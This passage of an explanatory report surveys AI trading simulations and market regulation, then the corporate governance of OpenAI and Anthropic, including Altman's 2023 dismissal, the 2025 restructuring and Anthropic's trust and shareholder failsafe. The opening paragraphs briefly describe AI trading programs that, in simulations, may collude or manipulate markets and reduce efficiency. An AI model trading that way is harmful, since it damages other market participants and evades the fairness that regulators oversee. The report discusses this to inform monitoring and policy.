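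AI traders were less successful in another simulation. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *Deep Learning to Trade*, found that programs learning in the same market disturb the returns that the others learn from, so all of them learn less well and their profits fall. Market efficiency and liquidity were also lower than in the study's benchmark. The authors warn against judging AI trading by how well one program does in a market that does not react to it.

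The two lines of research reach different conclusions about whether AI traders will profit at one another's expense or at everyone else's, but both find that the market can be harmed. All these results come from simulations or models. Real markets have more participants, changing conditions, and people who can switch a program off, any of which might disrupt a pattern that a program took many rounds to learn. The results therefore support monitoring for collusion and manipulation, but they do not show how much of either is already happening.

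### Reform and the case for existing law

In 2020 Magnuson called regulators "properly equipped" for AI, but he now describes the legal frameworks as "ill-equipped". He also places less emphasis on human error and more on weaknesses particular to AI. These changes bring his view closer to those of Allen and of Fletcher and Le, whose "But see" footnote no longer describes his position.

He ends by proposing a series of escalating reforms. Other authors' proposals also range from mild to strict. At the mild end, Professor Lin recommends in Temple Law School's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* that regulators revive disclosure, examinations by human staff and stress tests, and adapt them to AI risks. Fletcher and Le would add rules for developers and data. Allen's proposal to require preapproval is stricter still, since it could keep a program off the market.

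Starting with mild measures fits Magnuson's 2020 worry that early rules may stifle useful technology, but it is hard to decide when to move to the next step. Disclosure might quickly show that many funds rent the same model, which would be a good reason to act.

Officials have taken an interest in these dangers, but their recent plans contain less about new rules for AI traders. The Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4*, part of a conference in May 2026, considered whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding, a worry much like Allen's "correlation by algorithm". Michael Selig, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has concentrated on the regulator's own use of AI. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that he discussed this in a speech that also addressed whether the rules adopted after the 2008 crisis had gone "too far".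 The Hill's opinion piece *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market* (2026) complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission gave AI surprisingly little attention in its draft plan for 2026–2030.

There is a reasonable case that regulators do not need many new rules. Most investment law applies whatever technology a firm uses, so a bank still has its duties when it hands a trade to a program. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against constant calls to "future proof" the law for AI and other new technologies, though not about trading in particular. Booth's work strengthens the case. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, a firm's existing duties can extend to foreseeable interactions with other traders, and exchanges can respond once the effects appear. British regulators can also use article 42 of the UK's markets regulation against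 defined practices that firms can identify in advance.

Booth finds that these powers do not clearly cover a buildup of similar positions that becomes visible only after many lawful decisions combine. A firm cannot see its competitors' positions, and an exchange may notice the pattern only once prices are already moving. Booth would therefore give responsibility to whoever can see the combined risk and coordinate a response.

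## Who controls AI companies: the journal's few pieces and the debate elsewhere

HBLR has published no article on who controls OpenAI or Anthropic, so the main accounts come from other law journals and a 2026 working paper by two Harvard scholars. Most of the debate concerns OpenAI, which began as a charity and has reorganised twice to raise money.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit and a capped-profit company

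Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Early supporters pledged $1 billion in donations, according to Weiss's article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026).

The directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and staff they needed. In 2019 they moved the business and its employees into a for-profit company that could sell stakes to investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later committed up to $13 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company.

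The new company capped what investors and employees could earn. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the remaining $500 million. According to media reports, later investors accepted lower caps, including 20 times on the first $1 billion Microsoft invested.

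Caps this high did little to restrain the profit motive, since an investor whose stake had grown tenfold could still profit from further growth. Weiss argues that a cap can even work against safety. Suppose the $10 million investor's stake would already pay the full $1 billion. A year of extra safety testing might make the company more valuable later, but she would get none of the gain and would bear the risk that a competitor overtakes the company. Large technology companies also invest for reasons a cap does not affect, such as early access to new technology.

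Before 2025, OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that the directors had no apparent obligation to investors, whom OpenAI had warned to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that typically only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, gives donors no such right.

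### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Journalists attributed the decision at least partly to worries about safety and the pace of commercialisation, though personal conflicts may have contributed. Investors had no vote. When an OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

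Employees and Microsoft had no vote either, but the company could not operate without them. Microsoft, which learned of the dismissal only minutes before it happened, offered jobs to Altman and then to everyone else at OpenAI. Within three days, more than 90% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, quote the letter's complaint that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Of the six people on the board before the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, although Altman regained his in March 2024.

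### Control and duties since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and a $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on removing the profit cap within two years. The open letter *Not for Private Gain*, signed by prominent AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October.

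The nonprofit is now called OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC. The business's shareholders no longer face a profit cap. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can veto certain major transactions.

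Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but only if holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. If votes matched those stakes, removing a director would have required Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held 47 of the 74 percentage points outside the Foundation, or about 64%. The Foundation would choose the replacements.

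The company's charter now requires its directors to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. On other matters, the directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but must balance shareholders' financial interests against the mission and the interests of other people the company affects. The Foundation's own directors still owe their duties to its charitable mission, and all but one of them initially also sat on the company's board.

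Investors gained little protection from this change. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that some person of sound judgement could approve. While the company is unlisted, shareholders need at least 2% of its shares to challenge such a decision, and directors without a conflict would not owe damages.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the mission, so that job falls mainly to the two attorneys general. They required the Foundation to keep a safety committee that can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. They can also intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the resolve, means or political influence to do so effectively.

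### HBLR's nearest pieces

Hillary Sale's "Monitoring Facebook", in Volume 12, is about a technology company dominated by its founder. In the opening lines, as given in the Harvard Business Law Review's technology list, Sale asks whether Mark Zuckerberg respects the law, his shareholders and his stakeholders, and answers that he appears not to. Monitoring is the core of directors' oversight duty, and it is hard to do when a founder has voting control. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so he can replace the directors who oversee him. OpenAI's board had the opposite problem in 2023, because it had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him.

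Founders like Zuckerberg usually keep control through dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. In his interview with Siegenthaler, Roberto Tallarita says he found that about two thirds of companies with such shares had chosen a similar or identical gap in voting power. He suspects that lawyers discourage their clients from choosing anything unusual. If so, a founder who wants an unusual structure to protect a mission may meet resistance from lawyers before any investor objects.

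Later in the interview, Tallarita calls it a "risky bet" to rely on managers' goodwill instead of giving somebody the right to hold them to account. He is talking about corporate purpose in general and never mentions AI. By his reasoning, the strict safety rule in OpenAI's charter would be better than the loose balancing that governs everything else, provided the attorneys general are willing to enforce the rule.

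Annabelle Hutchinson's column is about "pracquisitions," deals in which a buyer obtains a company's most valuable assets without buying the company. In the abstract published by the Harvard Business Law Review, she explains that this approach makes deals more efficient but also lets the buyer work around antitrust scrutiny. AI companies suit such deals because much of their value lies in a few researchers and in technology that another company can license. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June.

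In an ordinary takeover, investors sell their shares to the buyer, and large deals require advance notice to the antitrust agencies. After a pracquisition, investors still own a company that has lost its leading staff, and their return depends on what the company does with the licence fee. Regulators can still intervene. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but then cleared it.

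Something similar nearly happened to OpenAI in November 2023. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and almost all of OpenAI's staff were ready to move to Microsoft. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any employees.

### Amoral drift

Scholars who write about OpenAI and Anthropic have made little visible use of HBLR. None of the Harvard Law Review chapter, Fried and Reiter's analysis of the two companies, or Weiss's description of their structures cites it. The chapter credits Tallarita with first applying the idea of "amoral drift" to AI companies, but he did so in the Harvard Business Review.

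The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to drop social commitments under market pressure. In a made-up example, a bidder offers $5 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling. She might give up $2,000 to keep the river clean, but if her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only a fifth of a cent to her. She sells, other shareholders reason the same way, and directors who fear such a bid may start polluting before one is made.

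*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts this theory to private companies. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people by limiting shareholders' power while giving large equity stakes to employees and suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder and can also withdraw labour or computing power that the company needs. OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023. A sale of their shares that closed the following February valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But they may also have believed that the board had made a mistake, and the chapter describes its account of their motives as speculative.

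One remedy would be to give employees fewer shares if the company misses its safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually pay out after three years, whereas some dangers could take decades to appear. A company could also issue bonds that it does not have to repay if it meets its social goals, though few investors are likely to want them. It would use the cash to pay staff and suppliers instead of giving them equity. The chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable and that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to private companies.

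OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, which came after the chapter, fits this theory only partly. Investors got rid of the profit cap, as the theory would predict, but nonprofit control survived because the company's origins as a charity gave two public officials a say.

### Mission guardians and Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter use "mission guardians" for people who can override investors to protect a company's social mission and who choose their own successors. Most critics expect guardians to give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

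Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel indefinitely, against the board's wishes. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

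Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to remove Altman put the whole company at risk and some of its more safety-minded researchers later left. This is weaker evidence than Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI was valued at $80 billion three months after the attempt, which suggests that the board endangered investors without doing them lasting harm, and the departures alone do not prove that the company became less safe. Two cases are also little evidence of how often guardians fail, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. They think another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely soon but becomes more likely over the decades, as new directors take over and circumstances change.

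They consider Anthropic less risky for investors. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and in 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose part of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and select their successors. The Trust holds special shares that pay no dividends but let it elect a majority of the directors, which in April 2026 meant four of seven. Some decisions may still require the consent of either a particular director, apparently one chosen by investors, or at least 61% of the board, and four of seven is only 57%.

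Investors also have what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a failsafe. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rises over time, but Anthropic had not disclosed it when the paper came out in May 2026. The company's seven founders then appeared to own slightly less than 2% each, or about 13% together. If votes matched shareholdings, they could have blocked a change on their own only with a required share above about 87%.

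Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to deter the Trust's directors from acting unreasonably. They doubt investors would use it if humanity were truly at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That is reassuring only if investors recognise the risk. Trustees and investors are most likely to clash when the evidence of danger is uncertain and the downside of caution is obvious, and the switch then favours the investors.

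The rules for enforcing the Trust have a similar bias. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The Harvard Law Review chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees for harming the company, but presumably not for allowing unsafe but profitable strategies.

A stock market listing makes it much easier for shareholders to challenge how directors balance profit and mission. Fortune (2026) reported in June, a month after the paper, that Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $7.6 billion. In a listed public benefit corporation, $2 million of shares is enough, so even a small fund that cares about safety can bring a case, though the courts would still defer heavily to the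 directors.

Fried and Reiter published their study as a working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute and summarised it in a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The institute's listing shows no forthcoming journal publication.

### Whether the law should require such structures

Supporters of these structures point out that the public bears much of the risk of AI but has no vote in the companies that build it. They also argue that governments struggle to regulate such a fast-changing technology, while a director with the right powers can block a dangerous release. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society for this reason.

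Companies controlled by foundations have also done fairly well commercially, according to research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter. Fried and Reiter reply that the best-known examples are poor guides to OpenAI. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs profits to support a school, and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk needs them to fund research, whereas OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profits.

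The objection on investors' behalf is that they supply the money while people they cannot remove decide how much of the return to sacrifice. Weiss argues that this can hurt the public too. Investors normally use board seats and vetoes to oversee a startup's founders, and if outsiders hold those powers, the startup may struggle to raise money even for useful and safe technology. A few companies can raise it anyway, but most startups have far less bargaining power. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021, when the median for such rounds was $11 million.

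Weiss also doubts that the structures reliably change decisions. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. They may also know less about the technology than its founders and so miss a danger an insider would notice. In his view, special legal forms add little because directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already put safety first if they can plausibly link it to long-term value. He advises regulators to look at who actually holds power in each company instead of treating any one structure as a standard.

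Competition limits what a single cautious company can achieve. If its guardians abandon a profitable but dangerous project, a rival without guardians can take it up. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

A legal requirement to have a committee would stop startups from gaining an advantage by going without one, but it would not by itself give the committee any power. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and its chair cannot sit on the board of the for-profit company. A committee that could only advise, or whose members the chief executive could replace, would probably have achieved little in November 2023. A rule for startups would also not cover Google and Meta, which develop competing models inside much larger companies.
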